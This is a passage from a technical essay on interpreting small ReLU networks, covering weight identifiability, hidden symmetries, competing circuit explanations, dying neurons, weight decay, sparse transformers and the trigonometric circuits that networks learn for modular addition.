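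The proof requires every kink to be visible in the output and the kinks of any two connected neurons to cross somewhere. It also excludes a set of exceptional networks that random weights have zero probability of producing. In experiments with trained and untrained networks, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two or more layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. It sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. Some of these cannot be determined, because a small change to the weight between two neurons has no effect if the neurons are never on together.

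The minimum circuit fails the first requirement. Its output bends only along x1 = x2, so the identity circuit's kink doesn't show there. We can't tell from its outputs whether the network carries x1 or x2, so we have to look inside it.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked when reordering and rescaling neurons are the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. They considered networks with one output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it, counting the inputs as a layer. For every such architecture, they constructed a network such that any "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function has the same weights, up to the order and scale of the neurons. In their network, a chain of kinks from later layers bends at each first-layer kink,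 which shows that the first-layer kink cannot come from a later layer.

Almost all networks are general, but most of the circuits in the earlier sections are not. The definition excludes networks in which neurons exactly cancel each other, or in which two neurons compute multiples of the same weighted sum on any of their pieces. The sign detectors use x and −x, so no identity circuit that contains them is general. The three-neuron minimum circuit is also wider than its input. The earlier argument about kinks lists all the possibilities for that circuit, so it is more informative there than the general theorem.

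Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, covered architectures in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. They proved that a set of weights with nonzero volume has no hidden symmetries. They also described four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A neuron stays off for every input, even after small changes to its weights.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together.
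- A later ReLU returns zero over a region and erases the differences that earlier layers created there.
- The relevant outputs of one layer all lie in a flat set of lower dimension, so the next layer's weights can tilt without changing anything.

The two versions of the deep identity circuit illustrate the second of these. If p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x), a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(p + w·n) outputs p for any w ≤ 0. The copying version uses w = 0 and the recombining version uses w = −1.

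Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by drawing 5,000 sets of random weights for each architecture and measuring the functional dimension of each resulting network. Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. A network with the maximum functional dimension probably has no hidden symmetries. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum when the number of inputs equalled the width of the hidden layers.

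| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were thus more common in deeper networks and less common in wider ones. But with the number of inputs held at five, extra width slightly lowered the share at the maximum. These networks had random starting weights, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work.

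Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed most of the remaining restrictions on architecture. Their result requires only at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Every such architecture has a whole region of weights that the function determines up to the order and scale of the hidden neurons, even when exceptional networks are included in the comparison. The largest functional dimension is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scale. With two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, this is 13 − 3 = 10.

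The same paper shows that a network with no spare neurons does not always have a unique circuit. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a region of weights in which no smaller version of the network computes the same function, but the weights can still change without affecting the function, in ways other than reordering neurons and rescaling their weights. The identity circuit with its free c is a simple but exceptional case. Their result is stronger because it holds throughout a region, so small changes to the weights do not remove this freedom. A researcher who has found the smallest network for a function may therefore have found only one of many circuits that compute it.

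### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network implements even when its weights are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate algorithm. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

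Eighty-five subnetworks still gave the right answer on the XOR data after the rest of the network was removed. The next step was to label each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its range of activity into a part that means 0 and a part that means 1. The labels had to be consistent from one layer to the next. On average, each subnetwork allowed about 536 complete sets of labels.

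They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a placement of these results in the neurons, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 placements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

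This ambiguity is easy to see in neurons that output amounts. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(a + b) outputs 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. In the small XOR circuit from the previous section, we can rule out the AND label because the other first-layer neuron already computes AND, and the next neuron couldn't compute XOR from two copies of AND. Larger networks allow more alternatives. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of both hidden layers from two to five, the median number of labelled subnetworks grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of valid placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled subnetwork.

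Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare neurons, which the network has to use when it computes more gates. The ambiguity persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced the output.

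These counts do not carry over directly to the minimum circuit. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, and agreement on those is a much weaker requirement than agreement on every flat piece of the plane. The tests also allowed an explanation to ignore neurons. Méloux and colleagues propose stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for every internal state or justify leaving it out. They do not think choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because this did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. The procedure above accounts for every neuron, which excludes many of these alternatives.

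The units can still be grouped in more than one way. The minimum circuit can be read as an identity circuit for x2 followed by a correction, or as a minimum circuit for nonnegative numbers, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), with an extra part, −ReLU(−x2), that handles negative values of x2. Both readings have the same formula and give the same result in every removal test. The first is preferable only for convenience, because each of its groups has a simple description for all inputs.

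### Neurons that serve many circuits

The procedure works best when each neuron has one short name. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a small network in which no neuron has one. The network's task, called Universal-AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, where each input is 0 or 1 and only a few are 1 at a time. The main setting has 100 inputs, three of them equal to 1, and a single layer of 1,000 hidden neurons. The inputs form 4,950 pairs, so there are too few neurons for each pair to have its own.

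After training, each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent order. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any chosen pair of inputs v1 and v2, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Newgas explains the circuit with a bias of 0.05 and, at first, no other active inputs:

| Neuron class | Neither input on | Only v1 on | Only v2 on | Both on |
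|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: only v1's weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: only v2's weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND. A third active input disturbs every neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class, so much of the disturbance cancels. For a different pair, the same 1,000 neurons divide differently among the four classes, and different readout weights compute that pair's AND.

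Every circuit therefore uses every neuron in the layer. Normalising the weights shows the two values clearly but doesn't give any neuron its own label. Removing single neurons also reveals little. With the simplified figures, about 560 neurons are in class A for a given pair, and removing one changes that pair's output by about 0.002 when both inputs are on. Newgas instead plots each neuron by its weights on a chosen pair of inputs and colours it by its readout weight for that pair. The four classes appear as four corners of the plot.

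The network did not form separate circuits even with 4,950 hidden neurons, enough to compute each pair exactly with its own neuron, ReLU(v1 + v2 − 1), so a shortage of neurons does not fully explain this arrangement. The arrangement depends on few inputs being active at once. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputs roughly proportional to the sum of the two inputs.

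*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes reading such networks through the signs of their weights. In their account, a feature corresponds to a particular group of neurons, called a code. For example, to compute x3 AND x6, a network can give both inputs a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 elsewhere. With a bias of −1, both neurons then compute ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The columns for x3 and x6 in the weight matrix have the same pattern, so someone looking for circuits can search for matching columns.

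Codes may share neurons. Suppose x2 AND x4 uses neurons 4 and 7. If only x2 and x3 are on, neuron 4 fires although neither AND is true, but neurons 7 and 10 stay off, so neither code is complete. The error stays small as long as the codes overlap little. In trained networks with one hidden layer, Adler and colleagues found such patterns much more often than chance would produce. For some logical formulas and for a one-dimensional vision task, they extracted all the codes from the weights without running the network. Accuracy broke down when the formulas needed more codes than the layer could fit.

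Signs are useful because positive rescaling never changes them. They also identify the four classes in Universal-AND, but all four sign combinations contribute to each output there, whereas a code in the theory of Adler and colleagues is a single shared pattern. For functions of real numbers, signs alone are not enough. Incoming weights of (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) have the same signs, but only the first belong to a difference detector. The evidence so far comes mainly from logical functions and single hidden layers, and Adler and colleagues describe their work on networks with more layers as preliminary.

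### Language models as readers of weights

Language models can now attempt this kind of reading. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from raw weights which game a small network had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model received every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places, and had no tools for calculating or for running the network.

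The model did well on calculations close to a network's inputs and outputs. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, it found a pattern of signs in the final layer that separates vehicles from animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs without changing what the network computes. The model found the vehicle group in its new position, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier, which had 99.57% accuracy, as a classifier of animal photographs, and named the output for trees "frog".

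The errors arose mainly in naming, the sixth step of the procedure above. A person who expects to find a minimum circuit could make the same mistake, and reordering the outputs is a quick way to expose it. In some cases the model also examined too few neurons. In a cat and dog classifier, it sampled 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and reported that the evidence for a class declined steadily from the top of the image to the bottom. Across all 78, the evidence peaked in the second of four rows.

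Ahmed ran most of the tests only once and did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the results do not refute the earlier report. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single answer may also be impossible for any reader. As a more direct test, Ahmed proposes giving the model a network and one input and asking for the exact output. For the three-neuron minimum circuit this takes a few multiplications, and checking the model's outputs at the five points used above would show whether it had read the whole function correctly.

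## What small networks learn when trained on simple functions

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. It may never find a circuit that someone has derived by hand. Osier gives no success rates for his check in code, but other researchers have measured how often training fails on the absolute value function.

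### Why deep, narrow networks fail on the absolute value

A deep network can contain the two-neuron circuit for |x|, since the remaining layers only have to pass its output on. In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained networks with ten layers, counting the output, and two neurons per hidden layer to compute |x| for inputs between −1.73 and 1.73. In about 90% of runs, the trained network returned the same number for every input, usually 0.87, the average of |x| over that range. This happened with three common ways of drawing the starting weights and with eight training algorithms.

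The cause is neurons that stop firing. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. If a neuron is off for every training example, small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so gradient descent does not change those weights. The neuron can recover only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization* (Shin and Karniadakis, 2019) calls a neuron dead if it outputs the same constant for every input.

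As *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) points out, if every neuron in a layer is dead, the whole network is dead, because no information about x gets through. The weights up to that layer then stop changing. Training can still adjust the later layers, but only to find the constant output with the smallest error, which for squared error is the average of the target function.

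A short calculation accounts for most of the failure rate. Random starting weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, and biases usually start at zero. For any given nonzero input, a neuron that receives a signal is therefore off with probability 1/2, and both neurons in a layer are off with probability 1/4. The chance that at least one of nine hidden layers is off is 1 − (3/4)^9, or about 92%. This is an upper limit on the chance that a network starts dead for all inputs, because a layer may be off for positive x and on for negative x. Networks can also die during training.

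Wider networks are much less likely to collapse. Lu and colleagues estimate that a ten-layer network has about a 1% chance of collapse with ten neurons per layer, over 10% with five and over 60% with three.

Shin and Karniadakis call a network trainable if the number of permanently dead neurons is small enough for the task. For |x|, ten live neurons out of the 18 would be enough, with two in one hidden layer and one in each of the other eight. A single neuron can carry x in the layers before the pair because x is bounded, and |x| in the layers after it because |x| is never negative. If all the neurons in any hidden layer are dead, the network can only output a constant.

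The same failure occurs with two inputs. Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 4 to output |x1 + x2| and |x1 − x2| together, and most ended up returning constants. One hidden layer can compute both outputs exactly with the sign detectors of x1 + x2 and the two difference detectors, which are the same four neurons as in the four-neuron minimum circuit.

Later work reduced the failure rate but did not eliminate it. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proposed drawing the starting weights from an asymmetric distribution, so that fewer neurons are off at the start. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) changes the training updates instead. The network still applies ReLU to compute its output, but the training algorithm calculates the updates as if each neuron had a smooth activation function whose slope is not zero for negative totals. A dead neuron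 therefore still receives updates and can switch on again. The table gives the results for the absolute value with ten-layer networks of width 2.

| Method | Constant output | Partly correct | Good fit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric starting weights | 93.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1,000 |
| Asymmetric starting weights | 40.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% | 1,000 |
| Smooth surrogate for the updates | 15% | 8% | 77% | 100 |

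The first two rows come from the 2019 experiments and the third from a later replication, so this is not a single controlled comparison.

Two other remedies, batch normalisation and SELU, worked in the 2018 experiments. Batch normalisation recentres each neuron's totals across a group of examples, so they are rarely all negative. SELU is an activation function that does not return zero for negative totals, but a network that uses it is no longer a ReLU network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not help.

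*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) prevents collapse by starting from an explicit construction instead of random weights. Finding a hand-derived circuit in such a network after training would be poor evidence that the circuit recurs, because the initial weights might already have contained it.

Dying neurons also occur outside toy problems. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, studied two kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, neurons in layers without skip connections were generally active less than half the time, and less often in layers closer to the output. Their analysis of a single neuron suggests that this can happen whatever the starting weights.

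The success rates in the table measure only the networks' outputs, so they don't show which circuits the networks learned. A network that fits |x| between −1.73 and 1.73 may use either the sign detectors or ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + c), the alternative pair for bounded inputs.

### Spare neurons and hidden circuits

Most practical networks have more neurons than they need, which makes training more reliable. For example, a one-hidden-layer network with zero biases can compute |x| only if it has neurons with positive input weights and neurons with negative ones. Two random neurons have input weights of the same sign half the time, but ten random neurons all have the same sign in only one network out of 512.

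Spare neurons make a trained network harder to interpret. In *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer*, Huang (2024) trained networks with nine hidden neurons on functions of one variable with four linear pieces. In one of these networks, four neurons were off over the whole input range, so only five had any effect. Huang's own construction also uses five neurons for four pieces. Arora and colleagues' bound is four neurons because it allows a constant at the output, which Huang's networks lack.

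In another of these networks, the kinks were at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and Huang found one group of three equivalent neurons and another of two. Each group counted as a single neuron. Normalisation removes both kinds of redundancy, provided the copies are exact.

Trained copies may differ slightly. Suppose a network computes |x| with four neurons, one pair with its kink at −0.01 and the other with its kink at 0.01:

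y = |x + 0.01|/2 + |x − 0.01|/2.

The output is 0.01 too high at x = 0 and exact wherever |x| > 0.01, so moving the kinks together would barely reduce the training loss. The absolute value circuit is still there, but its readout weights are spread over several neurons. A researcher who merges only identical neurons would count four and might miss the circuit. With a tolerance of 0.02 for the position of a kink, the four neurons merge into the two sign detectors.

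### Which circuits weight decay favours

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, might make such networks tidier. The most common form, weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant λ, to the training error. A reader asked Osier whether regularisation would push the identity circuit's nonzero weights towards 1. He replied that he had not tested this, but most of the answer can be worked out with algebra.

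Let a neuron with no bias have incoming weight w and readout weight v. Rescaling the neuron changes both weights but not the product of their sizes, and

w² + v² = (|w| − |v|)² + 2·|w|·|v|.

The sum is therefore smallest when the two weights have equal size. In the identity circuit, each neuron's two weights have a product of 1, so both have size 1 and the neuron contributes 2 to the penalty. With an incoming weight of 2 and a readout weight of 0.5, it would contribute 4.25.

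Weight decay pushes the weights towards 1 and −1, but they end up slightly smaller in size, because shrinking them a little below 1 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. For inputs spread evenly around zero whose squares average 1, with λ = 0.01, the best slope is 0.98 and the weights have a size of about 0.99.

The result also depends on how the penalty treats biases. If x is never below −10 and the penalty leaves out biases, the single neuron ReLU(x + 10) adds 2 to the penalty, whereas the two sign detectors add 4. Weight decay then favours a network without the sign detectors. If the penalty includes biases, the single neuron adds much more because of its bias of 10.

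For a neuron with several inputs, the length of its incoming weight vector replaces |w|. The neuron's minimum contribution is then twice the product of this length and the absolute value of its readout weight. The sum of these minimums can be used to compare circuits that compute the same function. These figures do not include biases.

| Function | Hidden neurons | Number | Least penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
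| Absolute value | ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute value for x ≥ −c | ReLU(x), ReLU(x + c) | 2 | 6 |
| Subtraction | Sign detectors of x1 and x2 | 4 | 8 |
| Subtraction | Two difference detectors | 2 | 5.66 |
| Minimum | Identity circuit for x2, one difference detector | 3 | 6.83 |
| Minimum | Identity circuit for (x1 + x2)/2, two difference detectors | 4 | 5.66 |

For the absolute value, weight decay favours the sign detectors over the alternative pair, and for subtraction it favours the difference detectors. For the minimum, it favours the circuit with more neurons.

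The two minimum circuits belong to one family. For any a between 0 and 1,

min(x1, x2) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 − a·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (1 − a)·ReLU(x2 − x1),

where an identity circuit carries the first two terms as a single number. Setting a = 0 gives the three-neuron circuit and a = 1/2 gives the four-neuron one. The least penalty is 6.83 at a = 0, 6.45 at a = 0.1, 5.99 at a = 0.25 and 5.66 at a = 0.5. Every member of the family computes the minimum exactly. A network with a spare neuron could therefore move gradually from the three-neuron circuit to the four-neuron one, with the penalty falling all the way and no increase in error.

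No other network with one hidden layer and zero biases can compute the minimum at a lower penalty. The neurons with their kink on the line x1 = x2 must supply the minimum's change in slope, which adds at least 2√2, or 2.83, to the penalty. These neurons output zero on the line, but the minimum of (s, s) is s, so other neurons must produce that output. Without biases, these other neurons form two groups, one on only for positive s and one on only for negative s. Each group adds at least √2, because a neuron's total grows fastest when its incoming weights point along the line. The penalty is therefore at least 4√2, or 5.66.

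This result is derived rather than experimental, but it can be tested. When many four-neuron networks are trained on the minimum with biases fixed at zero, weight decay should make normalised incoming weights of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) more common. The prediction could fail if training stops too early, since weight decay acts slowly, or if neurons die during training. If it holds, Osier's claim about shared parts would still stand, because both circuits consist of an identity circuit and difference detectors, but this kind of training would tend to produce a different network from his smallest one.

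Weight decay does not favor merging duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons compute the same difference with readout weights −0.4 and −0.6. If each neuron's input and readout weights are rescaled to minimize the penalty without changing its contribution to the output, the pair's total penalty equals that of a single neuron with readout weight −1, rescaled the same way.

### A network trained on cubic polynomials

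A project from July 2026 looked for familiar mathematics in a larger network. The network took x and two coefficients, a and b, as inputs and learned to compute a cubic polynomial at x, where a is the coefficient of x². It had four hidden layers of 64, 64, 64 and 15 ReLU neurons, and it fitted the polynomials very closely.

The 15 neurons in the last hidden layer had no obvious individual meanings, so the project trained a sparse autoencoder on their values. This second network represented the values as combinations of 64 features, with at most four active for any input, and reproduced them almost perfectly.

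The first hypothesis was that features would mark landmarks of the curve, such as its roots or turning points, but the correlations were inconclusive. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, then searched the feature values for patterns and found nine features that depended on x and a only through x + c·a and did not change with b. The best value of c differed between features, with a median of 0.3.

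This is close to the first step of Cardano's sixteenth-century method for solving cubic equations, which sets t = x + a/3 and replaces x with t − a/3. Expanding x³ then produces the term −a·t², expanding a·x² produces +a·t², and the two cancel. The remaining polynomial has no squared term and is easier to solve. The network, however, only had to evaluate the polynomial, not solve it.

A value of c near 1/3 can also arise without such a substitution. The output changes with x at the rate 3x² + 2ax, plus a term that involves b but not x or a, and it changes with a at the rate x². If x, a and b vary independently and a and b average zero, the rate for x averages three times the rate for a. On average, the output is therefore most sensitive to the combination x + a/3, and a network could learn it for that reason alone.

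Other training ranges would distinguish the two explanations. If x ran from 0 to 1 and a from 0 to 2, with b still averaging zero, the average rates would be 2 and 1/3. Sensitivity would then give c = 1/6, while Cardano's substitution would still give 1/3.

The project tested the features by multiplying their values and watching the output. The curve stretched vertically, whereas a sideways move might be expected if the features carried out Cardano's shift. This result is hard to interpret, because only a weighted sum separates the last hidden layer from the output. Multiplying a group of features by 1.5 increases the group's contribution to the output by half. If the group supplies most of the output, the curve has to stretch, whatever the features represent. Changing features in an earlier layer would be a better test, since later layers could still use a shifted coordinate.

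The nine features came from a single network, so even a clear result would not have shown recurrence across networks. The project also trained 49 smaller networks, but each learned one fixed cubic and took only x as input. The coefficient a was therefore constant within each network, and x + a/3 differed from x only by a constant, so these networks provide no evidence on whether the combination recurs.

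The result also gives limited evidence about circuits, because the autoencoder uses only the neurons' values and does not show which weights compute x + c·a or which later computation depends on it. The autoencoder's features are also not fixed linear combinations of neurons, because it allows at most four to be active at once and can switch one off when others are stronger. Training several networks from different starting weights and tracing x + c·a through their weights would provide much better evidence.

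### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also change the training to make the resulting circuits easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

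The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

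The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and 12 nodes, which include neurons and the channels that carry values between layers. One early neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the circuit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The two signals are related much like |x| and x, since the first detects a mark of either kind and the second gives its kind as a sign.

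A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers in code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. From this interpretation, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause an error, and that a very long list would dilute the average. These predictions support the interpretation more strongly than a plausible description of each part would.

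Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. In a few cases, the researchers merged apparently redundant nodes by hand and rescaled the result, much like the merging step for ReLU networks. They warn that merging can hide cases where the nodes also do different jobs. Sparse training also left many dead neurons, which made it less efficient.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights would favour a different circuit for the minimum than weight decay does. Leaving out biases, each of the two three-neuron circuits has seven nonzero weights (four incoming and three readout), while the four-neuron circuit has 12. The three-neuron circuits are the only one-hidden-layer networks that can compute the minimum for all inputs with seven nonzero weights, because any circuit with four or more neurons needs at least nine. Finding one of them after training with such a limit would therefore reveal little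 about which circuit ordinary training tends to produce.

The same concern applies to the language models. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that sparse and ordinary models share circuit patterns, but their evidence is preliminary. For example, the two kinds of model predict largely the same pieces of text well or poorly, but they could do this with different circuits.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, adding connections that translated between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This suggests that the ordinary model has a corresponding feature. However, the sparse model did not learn its feature independently, because training rewarded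 it for matching the ordinary model.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained, and that the results do not guarantee success with more capable systems.

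## Recurring circuits in networks trained on modular and group arithmetic

To find out whether circuits recur, researchers need many trained networks and a task small enough to check completely. Addition modulo n, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n, has become a standard choice. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. For n = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, each with one right answer, so researchers can test a network on every input. Training takes minutes, so they can train a hundred networks from different random weights and compare them.

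Researchers usually train the networks on some of the pairs and test them on the rest. The networks often fit the training pairs early but answer the test pairs correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. Success on unseen pairs shows that a network has learned a method and not just memorized answers.

These networks have a separate input for each of the n numbers, which is 1 when that number is present and 0 otherwise, so they do not receive a number such as 9 as a quantity. A neuron's incoming weights therefore work as a table, with one entry for each value of a and one for each value of b, and the neuron adds the two entries that apply. The network outputs n scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

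The parts from earlier sections can solve this task with three hidden neurons. If the table entries are the numbers themselves, each neuron can use the sum s = a + b, and the remainder is

r = ReLU(s) − n·ReLU(s − n + 1) + n·ReLU(s − n).

On the clock, s = 14 gives 14 − 36 + 24 = 2. The last two neurons form the whole-number ramp, which here subtracts n once the sum reaches n. If each answer c then gets the score 2cr − c², the highest score goes to the right answer, c = r. Kratsios and colleagues use their circuits for binary digits in a much larger hand-built solution for addition modulo a power of two.

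With more than two summands, the three-neuron design needs another ramp for every further multiple of n that the sum can reach. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that if a ReLU network computes the remainder exactly from the sum of m numbers, its number of slope changes must grow at least in proportion to m, but that two neurons using sine instead of ReLU are enough for any fixed m.

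The trained networks that researchers have analyzed store waves in their weight matrices and use neither hand-built design. Weight decay may be part of the reason, since the three-neuron circuit for n = 59 has readout weights as large as 6,844.

### Numbers on circles

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. It represents the numbers as points on circles, each with a whole-number frequency k. On each circle, the number a sits at an angle of k·a/n full turns, where n is the modulus. With n = 12 and k = 1 this is the ordinary clock face, and with k = 5 each hour moves the hand by 150°. The weights store the sines and cosines of these angles. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and because a full turn returns to the same point, the result is the sum modulo n. If a, b and c have the angles α, β and γ, the candidate answer c gets the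 score cos(α + β − γ), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so trained networks usually add the scores from several frequencies. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network that adds modulo 59 using the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four have equal weight, the scores are as follows.

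| Answer is off by | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Frequency 12 alone hardly distinguishes the right answer from one that is off by 5, because 5 × 12 = 60 steps is one step more than a full turn. The other frequencies bring the wrong answer's total score down to 0.85. The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 19, and it scores less than half as much as the right answer.

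### How the ReLU layer adds angles

A neuron can only add its two table entries, whereas the score needs the cosine of the summed angle. Suppose the entries are cos(α + φ) and cos(β + φ), where φ is a fixed shift called the neuron's phase. Their sum is

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = 2·cos((α − β)/2) · cos((α + β)/2 + φ).

This contains half the required angle, and ReLU doubles it. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and the |t| term produces the doubling because |cos u| completes two cycles for every one of cos u. A readout weight of cos(γ + 2φ) then picks out the doubled angle.

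Five neurons with evenly spaced phases show the effect. For 9 + 5 on the clock with k = 1, the angles are 270° and 150°.

| Phase φ | Total | After ReLU | Readout weight for answer 2 | Readout weight for answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.91 | −0.59 |
| 144° | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 216° | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.67 | −0.95 |
| 288° | −0.74 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

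The answer 2 scores 0.51, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.45 and 0.44. With more and more neurons at phases in between, the sum approaches the area under a curve, which calculus gives exactly:

∫ ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(α + β − γ),

where φ runs once round the circle. Multiplying the five-neuron score by the spacing between phases, 2π/5, gives 0.64, close to the exact value of 0.67.

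Yip and colleagues therefore describe the ReLU layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Earlier work had identified this layer's inputs and outputs but had confirmed the doubling only by testing every input.

They tested the account on the weights of a simplified transformer with 512 hidden neurons. For most neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in the total, and the phase in the readout weights was almost exactly twice the phase in the incoming weights, as the integral requires. The phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. When they ran all the inputs, the sum of rectangles differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%.

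As a stricter test, Yip and colleagues bounded this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. Their upper bounds ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These are loose because the calculation ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They are still tighter than the naive bound of 85%, so knowing the mechanism saves work in predicting what the layer computes.

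The account held for most of 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's incoming weights had the same main frequency as its readout weights. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies, of which 295 had measured errors below 10%. The phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 of the 100.

### Repairing a weak spot

The factor 2·cos((α − β)/2) makes the scores depend on the difference between the two numbers. For 9 + 3 on the clock, the angles differ by 180° and the factor is zero. All five neurons then have a total of zero, so all twelve answers tie. Zhong and colleagues found this method in 2023 and named it the pizza algorithm to distinguish it from Nanda and colleagues' clock algorithm, whose scores don't have this factor.

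Trained networks largely compensate for this weakness. Yip and colleagues found that about 84% of neurons across their networks carry a second, smaller wave at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the right answer is proportional to −cos(α − β), so it helps most where the main wave fails. As a result, the plain formula cos(α + β − γ) explains 98% of the variation in the main network's scores, while the pizza formula explains only 86%, so someone who looked only at the scores would have classified the network as a clock.

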